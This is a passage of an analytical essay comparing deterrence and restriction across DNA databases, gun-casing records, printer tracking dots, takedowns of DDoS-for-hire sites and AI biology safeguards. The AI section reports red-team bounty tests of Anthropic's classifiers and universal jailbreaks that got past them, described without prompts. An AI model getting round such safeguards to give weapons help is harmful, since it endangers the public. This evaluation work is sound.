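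Even if sampled offenders stop, others could take their place, for example by stealing the cars they leave alone. Doleac therefore looked at total crime in each state, and estimated that the growth of the average database between 2000 and 2010 cut violent crime by 7 to 45 per cent and property crime by 5 to 35 per cent. Doleac concludes in *DNA Databases Deter Crime* that crime was reduced and not redistributed. The ranges are very wide, and burglary showed no significant change. Laboratories gave burglary evidence a low priority, which might explain this, but new burglars might also have replaced the old ones.

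The databases were cheap at any point in those ranges. Doleac puts the cost of preventing one additional serious crime at under $600 with DNA profiles, about $7,600 with longer sentences and at least $26,300 with extra police. The loss of privacy is harder to express in dollars. Identifying people can also backfire. Doleac cites several studies in which public registers of sex offenders failed to reduce reoffending by the people on them, possibly because the stigma kept them from returning to ordinary life.

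### Maryland's cartridge cases

A pistol scratches each cartridge case as it fires, and an examiner can often match the scratches to the gun. In 2000 Maryland passed a law requiring manufacturers to fire every new handgun and put the empty case in the box. The dealer sent the case to the state police, who photographed it. If a case later turned up at a shooting, software would search the photographs and identify the gun, even if nobody had found the gun itself. A county prosecutor said in Capital News Service's *Lawmakers Consider Scrapping Signature Gun Program* (2005) that the system could eventually equal fingerprints and the DNA database.

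By September 2014 the police had 304,548 shell casings and had made 26 matches, according to Maryland State Police's *Maryland Shell-Casing Reference Database* (2014). That is a rate of 0.0085 per cent. Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Public Safety* (2015), an analysis of the bill to repeal the law, compares this with 1.8 per cent for the state's DNA database. New York's version held 380,833 samples and produced two matches in eleven years. The comparison with DNA is a little unfair, because a DNA database consists largely of people already arrested or convicted, while most handguns are never used in a crime. But that was also a flaw in the plan, because Maryland was paying to record a huge number of guns that no detective would ever look for.

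The 26 matches were also less useful than they appear. Cox, in *Md. ends gun ‘fingerprint’ database after 15 failed years*, reports that in every case investigators already knew which gun they were looking for. In the first, a murder outside a restaurant, they had charged the suspect before they consulted the database. They suspected a gun that the suspect's girlfriend had bought a month earlier, and asked for its cartridge case. Cox puts the programme's total cost at about $5 million, or roughly $190,000 per match.

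Poor matching was the most basic problem, and a search sometimes returned hundreds of candidates. Maryland stopped photographing cartridge cases in 2007 and later sued the system's manufacturer, which settled for $390,000. Dealers still had to send in cases until the repeal took effect in October 2015, and the collection filled three rooms of an old fallout shelter.

Better software might not have been enough. The National Academies' chapter *Feasibility of a National Reference Ballistic Image Database* calculates how accurate the matching would have to be. If a database holds N cartridge cases, and p is the chance that a wrong case looks more like the one from the crime scene than the right case does, then on average N × p wrong cases will rank above the right one. For the right case to appear in the top ten 90 per cent of the time, p must be no more than about 6.2 ÷ N, or 0.000062 for a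 database of 100,000. In the best set of test images, the most pessimistic estimate of p was 0.002, which would put some 200 wrong cases ahead of the right one. The most optimistic estimate for the same images met the 90 per cent target, but the other sets did much worse.

Many crime guns weren't in the database. Thomas Hutchins, the head of the state police, told Police Magazine that guns from crime scenes had not necessarily been sold in Maryland. Revolvers, which don't eject their cases, were among the guns that police traced most often. Age was also a problem, because guns that police traced in 2012 had first been registered almost thirteen years earlier on average. The state police argued in 2014 that the oldest entries were only then reaching the age at which more matches could be expected. That was a fair point about the guns' age, but without a working image search, a detective still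 had to guess which gun to check.

Even a perfect match would have identified only the gun, because the database left out the buyer's name and the police destroyed the sales forms after entering the other details. An investigator would still have had to get the first buyer's name from the dealer and then trace the gun through any later sales or thefts. In 1999, federal agents succeeded in only about half of their attempts to trace guns to their first sale.

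Supporters of the programme blamed its low number of matches on the police not searching enough, and the National Academies agreed that this was a major reason. Detectives had to send their evidence to a special site before anyone could compare it. The federal database, which holds cartridge cases from crime scenes and from guns that police have seized, has done better with the same basic science. The Marshall Project's *This Machine Could Prevent Gun Violence If Only Cops Used It* (2016) describes how the database linked four guns to a triple homicide in Louisiana and to several other shootings, which led investigators to a witness who helped convict the main suspect. Every entry in the federal database already has some connection to an investigation, so a match between two entries is more likely and more useful.

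Maryland's law is unlikely to have deterred shootings for long, because it did not noticeably raise anyone's chance of getting caught.

### Printer dots and banknotes

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one series of Xerox machines. Each dot is less than a millimetre across, and EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a 15 by 8 grid that repeats over the page. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* explains that the grid records the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, admitted making a deal with some manufacturers, ostensibly to catch counterfeiters.

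A serial number identifies only the printer. To identify the person who printed a page, investigators would also need a record of who bought the printer and a way to tell which of its users printed the page. The time stamp would help in an office where people log in to print. It would be much less useful if the buyer had paid cash or resold the printer.

According to EFF, PC World reported in 2004 that governments were already using the dots to track counterfeiters. This suggests the dots are of some use to investigators, but doesn't show how many forgers they have helped to catch. They can have deterred few forgers before 2004, because the manufacturers had said so little about them. Publicity since then may have deterred more, or it may have taught the more careful forgers to avoid colour laser printers. Counts of convictions could not show whether the dots deter forgery, for the same reason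 that they were misleading in the early work on DNA.

The dots take away some privacy from users, including the vast majority who never forge anything. EFF's lawyer Lee Tien warned that they make it easier for governments to find dissidents who print pamphlets, and the group said that no law prevented such abuse. Users also can't easily tell which printers add a code. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* includes models on which testers saw no dots, but EFF added a warning in 2017 that all recent commercial colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code.

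Printing equipment can also block the copying of banknotes. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) announced a system that stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected banknote. Manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. A confidential draft, *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (2008), lists all the major inkjet makers among the companies working with the central banks and says they were phasing in such measures. A colour printer may therefore combine both strategies, with one feature that blocks forgery and another that helps to trace anyone who gets past it.

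The refusal burdens honest users unusually little, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a convincing copy of a banknote. Central banks also design the notes, so they can hide a digital watermark in the artwork for software to recognise. AI companies lack this advantage, because nobody can put a similar mark on a dual-use request for help with hacking. According to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system does not track users.

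How much counterfeiting it prevents is unclear. Currency News reports that the group, which represents 35 central banks, renewed its contract for the watermark technology two years early and extended it to the end of 2029. The banks evidently think the technology is worth paying for, but the renewal doesn't measure its effect on counterfeiting. A proper test would compare forgeries of protected and unprotected notes before and after the protection was introduced, check whether forgers had moved to other equipment, and account for new banknote designs and falling cash use.

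### What attribution needs in order to deter

Attribution deters only if the mark survives until someone finds it, it leads to a person, someone looks for it, and potential offenders know all this. These conditions multiply, like the stages between a crime and a conviction, so if any one is close to zero, the deterrent effect is too. DNA met all four conditions in Denmark. Offenders find it hard to avoid leaving DNA at a crime scene, it belongs to one person (identical twins aside), the police searched for matches, and the men in the database knew they were in it. Maryland's cartridge cases failed mainly on the second and third conditions. The printer dots lead to a machine rather than a person, and for years few people knew about them.

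AI companies add watermarks to images and sound as well as text. They also attach provenance records to files, signed statements of which tool made the file and when. These records are easily lost, because a website that converts or compresses an uploaded image may discard them. Watermarks in images tend to survive such handling better, though paraphrasing may remove those in text. A missing mark is therefore very weak evidence that AI wasn't used, especially since people can use open-weight models that add no mark.

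Most of these marks also identify the tool but not the user, like knowing a printer's make without its serial number. To identify the user, the provider would have to include an account number in the mark or search its logs for the output, and the account might be in a false name. Someone also has to run the right detector, because one company's detector may not recognise another's watermark.

A label that reads only "made with AI" may help viewers judge an image, but it does little to deter the person who made it. The closest equivalent to the Danish DNA sample would be an account tied to a verified identity, whose holder knows that the provider keeps records investigators can obtain.

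## Websites that sell cyberattacks: takedowns, sentences and warnings

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer or website with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot get through. Websites known as booters sell these attacks by subscription. Police in Europe and North America have tried both strategies against them, closing the sites in some cases and arresting operators or warning customers in others. Researchers count the attacks weekly, so they can compare the two strategies on the same offenders.

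### What booters sell and how researchers count attacks

Booters usually charge $10 to $20 a month for attacks strong enough to disconnect a home user or a website without specialist protection, according to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). The customer needs no technical skill. Most attacks hit gaming websites and home users, who are presumably playing online games against the customer. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) also mentions teenagers who disrupt online exams at school. Police believe the users are mostly minors, and many users wrongly think booters are legal.

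Many booters bounce their attacks off badly configured machines on the internet. The booter sends such a machine a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the machine sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers run decoys that look like these machines but record the victim's address instead of sending the reply. Decoys miss other kinds of attack, so Collier and colleagues also collected the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. Operators could invent these totals, but most of the totals varied as real counts do, and they fell at the same times as the decoy counts.

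Police actions against booters can affect the whole market at once, which makes it hard to find a suitable control group. China seemed unaffected, but attacks there did not follow the same pattern as in other countries. Collier and colleagues instead used an interrupted time series, which compares the attacks in each week with the number that earlier trends would predict. In simplified form, their model is

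log(Aₜ) = a + b × t + sₜ + d × Iₜ.

A is the expected number of attacks in week t, a is a constant, b is the underlying trend, and s adjusts for the season. I is 1 during a suspected disruption and 0 otherwise, so d measures the size of the disruption. After the FBI seized a group of booters in December 2018, d was −0.393. Since e to the power −0.393 is about 0.675, attacks were roughly a third below the level expected without the disruption.

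The model covers June 2016 to April 2019. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell significantly below the prediction, and found five that matched known events.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a vDOS offender, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
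| Court sentences a man behind the Mirai attacks, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Matching events to drops after finding the drops makes coincidences more likely, and Collier and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect.

### Sentences and arrests

Sentences had no consistent effect on attacks, although the largest fall in the table followed one. In April 2017 a British court gave the 19-year-old operator of a booter called Titaniumstresser 24 months in custody, and attacks did not drop significantly. The two sentences that coincided with drops kept the offenders out of prison. After a British court imposed the vDOS sentence, attacks fell significantly in Russia and France but not in the United States. A follow-up paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier,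 Thomas and colleagues, 2021), suggests that other disruptions were responsible, such as large booters shutting down temporarily for their own reasons.

Arrests did little better. The follow-up identified 45 arrests in five campaigns, and the three campaigns that accounted for 38 of them had no significant effect on attacks. Interviews with nine booter operators and messages from 236 chat channels help explain this. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt safe from arrest, while customers thought they were too unimportant for the police to bother with. Operators assumed that anyone who got caught had made a mistake they themselves would avoid. None of the chat messages discussed sentences, which fits Pickett and Roche's doubts about whether people notice changes in the risk of punishment.

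### Closing the sites

Closures had longer-lasting effects when they covered much of the market. HackForums was a large hacking forum where many booters advertised, and its owner closed the booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. Customers lost the place where they compared services, and attacks stayed below the expected level for 13 weeks. The closure may not be the only cause, because police in several countries arrested 34 people during those weeks, in a December 2016 operation against booter users.

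Webstresser was the biggest booter when police closed it, and some smaller booters disappeared too, probably because they were reselling its attacks. The market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

The FBI's action in December 2018 immediately took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest. The third eventually held about 60 per cent of the market. Attacks did not start growing again until March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. However, the 40 per cent fall that began in late October had lasted up to the FBI's action, so it is impossible to tell from the decoy counts alone whether the seizures caused the later fall. The booters' own totals are better evidence, because they dropped sharply when the sites closed.

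Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. One operator had already registered a spare web address, which was among the million most popular sites within three days of the seizure, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

Restricting payments also put customers off. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a booter whose customers could no longer pay through PayPal after PayPal closed accounts linked to such services. Only 11 per cent of those who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, although vDOS probably remained profitable.

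### Warning people as they search

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared to people in the United Kingdom who searched for terms related to booters. Gaming services usually match players with others in the same country, so attacks on British targets are a reasonable guide to what British customers were doing.

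Collier and colleagues compared attacks in Britain and the United States, using an index that set each country's June 2016 level to 100. During 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the slope fell to −0.1 for Britain and rose to 6.8 for the United States. Attacks in Britain stayed flat until August, then grew again. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

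Collier and colleagues argue that new customers relied on a common belief that booting was harmless and practically legal, and that the adverts worked by undermining this belief rather than by making punishment seem more likely. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, the adverts removed an excuse, which should work best on people who have some scruples.

Later campaigns were less successful. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tested seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022 by comparing changes in attacks in six European countries that ran adverts with changes in six that did not. The results were mixed, and the paper concluded that the adverts were not clearly effective in the short term. The study deserves more weight than a comparison of two countries during one campaign, but it was not an exact repeat, because some of the later adverts also covered other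 kinds of hacking and Google stopped the Norwegian campaign early. Fewer people may also have believed booters were legal by then, which would have left the adverts with less to correct.

### The international takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 returned, after a median of 19 hours. Most of those used nearly the same name with a different ending. The new addresses received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones had.

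Vu and colleagues modelled four sets of data and estimate that attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. Converting their coefficients into percentages, as in the 2018 example, gives falls of 39 and 43 per cent in two networks of decoys, 13 per cent in the booters' own totals, and 16 per cent in the security company NETSCOUT's records of the type of attack most associated with booters.

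Some of the fall may have been seasonal. The same calculation for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, gives falls of 37 per cent in one of the decoy networks and 18 per cent in the NETSCOUT data. The other two datasets showed no significant change that year. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may be an upper bound on the takedown's effect.

Police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, belonging to 11 booters. All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours, and none of the four datasets showed a significant fall in attacks. This operation was much smaller than the first, and its targets were more determined. Nine of the 11 had already come back from the first seizure, while less committed operators had left the market. The median time booters took to get a site working after registering a new address also fell, from eight hours to two. The two largest booters, which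 accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both seizures.

The number of attacks recovered even though the reopened sites remained much less popular. Customers had presumably found new booters or other methods, so closing particular sites had not removed the demand.

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that they had contacted the police. These sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the first takedown. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the larger aim was to make customers worry that any new booter might belong to the police. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than five years earlier and fewer claims that booters were legal. One operator wrote the day after the seizures that this source of income was too risky. These changes in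 attitude may last longer than a six-week fall in attacks, but the researchers could not link them to any particular measure.

### Operations in 2025 and 2026

Police have since put more effort into warning customers. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* reports that 21 countries began a joint action week on 13 April 2026, sending more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, seizing 53 web addresses and arresting four people. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had obtained details of more than three million user accounts from seized databases. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) also describes search adverts aimed at young people and warnings on the blockchains that customers use for payment. These figures measure police activity and do not show whether attacks fell.

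Booters were still returning after seizures. The US Justice Department seized one of NightmareStresser's addresses in 2022 and another in September 2026. Greig (2026) cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*.

### What applies to AI

The booter evidence is most relevant to people who misuse AI without much skill or planning. Booter customers could switch to another website, but they had to find it, pay for it and trust it, and many apparently didn't bother. A refusal or a ban could therefore stop some AI users even when another model would help them. But booter attacks returned within weeks, which suggests that the overall effect may not last.

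AI providers can also warn people more precisely than the police could. The National Crime Agency had to guess someone's intentions from a search, but a provider can see the request and explain in the refusal that the act is illegal. The mixed results of the later adverts are a reason to test such warnings before relying on them.

Webstresser's closure shows the value of acting against a shared supplier. Many AI apps depend on another company's hosted model, and that company can cut off similar harmful apps at once. An operator who runs an open-weight model on rented computers can avoid this cutoff and reopen under a new name, much as booter operators do.

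Closing a booter affects few legitimate users because hardly anyone uses one lawfully, whereas closing a general-purpose AI model would affect everyone who relies on it. The effect of closing an AI model would also be harder to measure, because a decoy records an attack whichever booter launched it, while each AI provider sees only its own users.

Committed offenders are much less likely to give up. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group, attacks websites in countries it considers enemies of Russia. Police disrupted it in July 2025 in Operation Eastwood, which *Estimating the Societal Cost of DDoS Attacks* (Álvarez, 2025) discusses, but in 2026 Aalto University's *Gamified DDoS attacks wage psychological warfare against NATO states, finds study* described recent attacks by the group on Israeli infrastructure. A warning about the law is even less likely to stop hackers whose own government has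 ordered the attack. Vu and colleagues still argue that it would be a significant success if only a few skilled individuals carried out DDoS attacks, because cheap subscriptions have made them a mass-market crime.

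## Biological weapons: refusals and filters

Most booter customers were casual offenders, and a closed website or a warning put some of them off for a while. Someone who wants to start an epidemic is likely to be far more determined, and a single success could kill a huge number of people. AI companies therefore rely mainly on restricting capabilities in biology, using a combination of refusals, classifiers and tiered access.

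### The undeterrable attacker

The threat of punishment deters only people who want to avoid it. Better logs would therefore do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or would welcome a trial for the publicity. Refusals and filters can still make the attack harder to carry out.

Criminal courts can't do much about governments either. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

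Liability works no better than prison against biological attacks. A court can't collect more than the attacker owns, and even a large AI company might be unable to cover the losses from an epidemic, while no payment can compensate the people who died. A contagious disease would also keep spreading after the police arrested the attacker.

Attribution can be slow, as it was after the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Nearly seven years later, prosecutors were preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, when he killed himself. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the delay did less harm than it might have with a contagious disease. But a filter on information would not have stopped Ivins, because he was already an expert on anthrax.

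Accountability could still help while an attacker is preparing. An attack may take months to organise, and a provider that notices the signs in its logs can alert the police. Accomplices and suppliers may fear prison even if the attacker doesn't. These are good reasons to keep logs, but a provider that has recognised a plot has no reason to keep answering the plotter's questions.

### How much AI helps a novice

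Withholding information prevents attacks only if attackers lack it, and sceptics say other obstacles usually stop them. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. Laboratory work depends on practical skills that people usually learn by working alongside a colleague.

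Test scores suggested that AI might make up for missing expertise. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such scores carry over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy, and the models ran without safety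 classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

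So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

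AI helped far more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets of questions that experts also answered, novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study had 57 participants and randomised only the 47 with technical backgrounds, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards were a weak barrier in mid-2025.

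The two results are compatible. AI gave novices knowledge they lacked, but knowledge was only part of what they needed in the laboratory. The sceptics were therefore largely right about novices using mid-2025 models.

Their case is weaker for people who already have laboratory skills. Neither study tested such people using AI. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes AI agents that can do some biological design work themselves. An expert could use them to test and refine many more designs than before.

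The models have also improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its newer model Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. This conclusion is more credible because Anthropic acted on it by blocking paying customers, although companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

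Attacks might not increase in proportion to novices' capabilities. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is informed guesswork, but doubling even a small risk matters when an outbreak could kill millions.

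### How a hosted model blocks a request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model how to make a virus more infectious. An input classifier checks the request first. If the request passes, the model may still refuse, because the developer has trained it to decline such questions. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier scores the text as the model writes it and cuts it off when the score crosses a threshold. Some providers then pass the request to a weaker model, so the user still gets a reply.

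The provider also keeps records, because a series of requests may reveal more than a single one. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable class of models to be kept for 30 days, and logs each time a person looks at the data. Reviewers can examine a flagged account's history and ban the user if it shows a harmful pattern.

Most of the flagged conversations that reviewers read will come from innocent people. If 10 of every 10 million conversations came from would-be attackers, a classifier that flagged all 10 and 0.05 per cent of the rest would flag about 5,000 innocent conversations. Only about one flag in 500 would be correct, so a flag alone is poor grounds for calling the police.

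Tiered access can give vetted scientists more permissive filters. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access, and its terms for trusted access limit customers to the legitimate research described in their approved application.

### Constitutional Classifiers

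Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of rules that permits some topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbids others, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They had a language model write examples of both, varied the examples by translating and rewording them, and trained the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

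To test a prototype, the researchers offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They chose this target because a novice would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours.

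None of the 113 reports that testers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no tester succeeded on more than six questions across all of their attempts.

Partial protection might be enough to stop an attacker. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, each step needs a detailed answer, and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting each answer. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But this assumes that the steps are independent, and someone who defeats a filter once may find the next question easier. An attacker could also fill gaps from textbooks or another company's model.

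The prototype used in the long human test was also too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks instead. It blocked over 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for a model that had only trained refusals. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. It also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

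Another comparison, using a sample of the human testers' prompts, separates the contribution of each layer.

| Safeguards on the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of these prompts failed even on the unguarded model, so the low figures partly reflect weak attacks. But trained refusals stopped few of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the classifiers stopped nearly all of them.

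*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose classifiers check an answer together with the request that led to it. The older system checked the two separately. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 queries, and 2 in a first version of the new one in 226,000. At the older rate, they would have found about 4 in that many queries, so the difference could easily be chance. A second version did better in a larger test, with 5 in 569,000 queries, where the older rate would predict about 11. However, experts working outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the second version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

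Judging the request and answer together took about 50 per cent more computing power than the older design, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for savings. Their final system starts with a check that needs very little computing power, because it reuses numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. Only exchanges flagged by this check go on to a more thorough one. This system uses less than a fortieth of the computing power of the first version. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, so the burden on ordinary users had become very small.

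Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That result is encouraging, but 1,700 hours is less than one person's full-time work for a year. A government or a well-funded group could spend much longer, and would not stop after earning a bounty. These filters probably keep out novices and slow down more capable attackers, but nobody has shown that they would stop a government.

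### What the filters cost biologists

Refusal rates are low on average, but filters restrict biologists much more than most users, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. When its classifiers detected a request about biology or chemistry, the system usually passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It broadened the restrictions because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

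Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards, taken together, activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes sessions with programmers and office workers who never ask about biology. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic knew the filter would catch many legitimate requests, but says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. On 7 August it announced a new classifier, trained on rewritten rules, that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular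 design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

An 85 per cent cut in two months suggests that most of the original blocking was unnecessary for safety, at least by Anthropic's later standard, and that a company can start with a crude restriction and narrow it fairly quickly. But the remaining blocks affect the people with the most to gain. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds drug design to the affected subjects and advises against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology. The checks also cover files and search results, so a document can cause a switch even if the user's question is harmless. Anthropic charges users, including honest ones, for requests that its biology classifier blocks, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

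Sending a request to a weaker model hinders a biologist less than refusing it outright. It also prevents less misuse, because an attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model and its filters allow.

Access for professionals came more slowly than the changes for everyone else. When Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, it kept biology and chemistry researchers on its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a special access programme. Vetted life scientists can now apply to use its most capable model for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards. On one set of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6, a gap Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The gap would presumably be wider on tasks drawn only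 from virology or drug design.

Vetting also takes time and favours established institutions. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. Students, small companies and laboratories in poorer countries may find it harder to qualify than large universities, even if their work is just as valuable.

### Attacks that never happened

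Nobody can count the biological attacks that these safeguards have prevented. Researchers were able to compare suicides before and after the change in household gas, and cyberattacks before and after the police seized booters, but biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison. All the evidence for refusals and filters in biology comes from tests that don't measure outcomes.

A few years without an attack would be very weak evidence that safeguards work. Suppose that without safeguards there would be one serious attack every 20 years on average. The chance of no attack in five years would be e to the power −0.25, or 78 per cent. If safeguards halved the rate, that chance would rise only to 88 per cent.

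The case for restriction depends on expected harm. Suppose a filter reduces the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000. It saves ten lives a year on average. If it also delays a treatment that would have saved 20 people a year, it does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real numbers. The size of the possible catastrophe justifies some restrictions even when their effects are uncertain, but not every restriction, because delays to medicine also cause deaths.

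### Screening DNA orders

To carry out a design from an AI model, an attacker may have to order DNA from a company that makes it. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, a specialist reviews it and checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The company can then refuse the order.

Screening DNA orders is a restriction that also leaves good records. An order normally comes with a name, a delivery address and a payment, whereas Maryland's gun database left out the buyer's name. Screening also works regardless of which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. Most scientists hardly notice it, because their orders don't match anything dangerous.

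AI can make the matching harder. In October 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that they had used AI tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. The altered versions had different sequences but might still work like the originals. Existing screening software did not detect them reliably, so the researchers worked with its makers to improve it. Afterwards the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they could not say how many would have been harmful. They also restricted their most sensitive data, which other scientists have to apply to see.

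The rules have developed more slowly than the software. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes American oversight as a mix of law, guidance and self-governance. It found no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme covering certain listed pathogens and toxins. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by the end of that year.

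Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union.

When screening is voluntary, a customer whom one company turns away can try another that doesn't screen. Companies that screen also bear an expense that competitors who don't screen avoid. A law requiring every seller to screen would solve both problems within a country, but not across borders. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, so a rule that covered only mail orders would miss DNA made this way unless the machines screened sequences too.

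## Hacking: bans, verified access and tracing attackers

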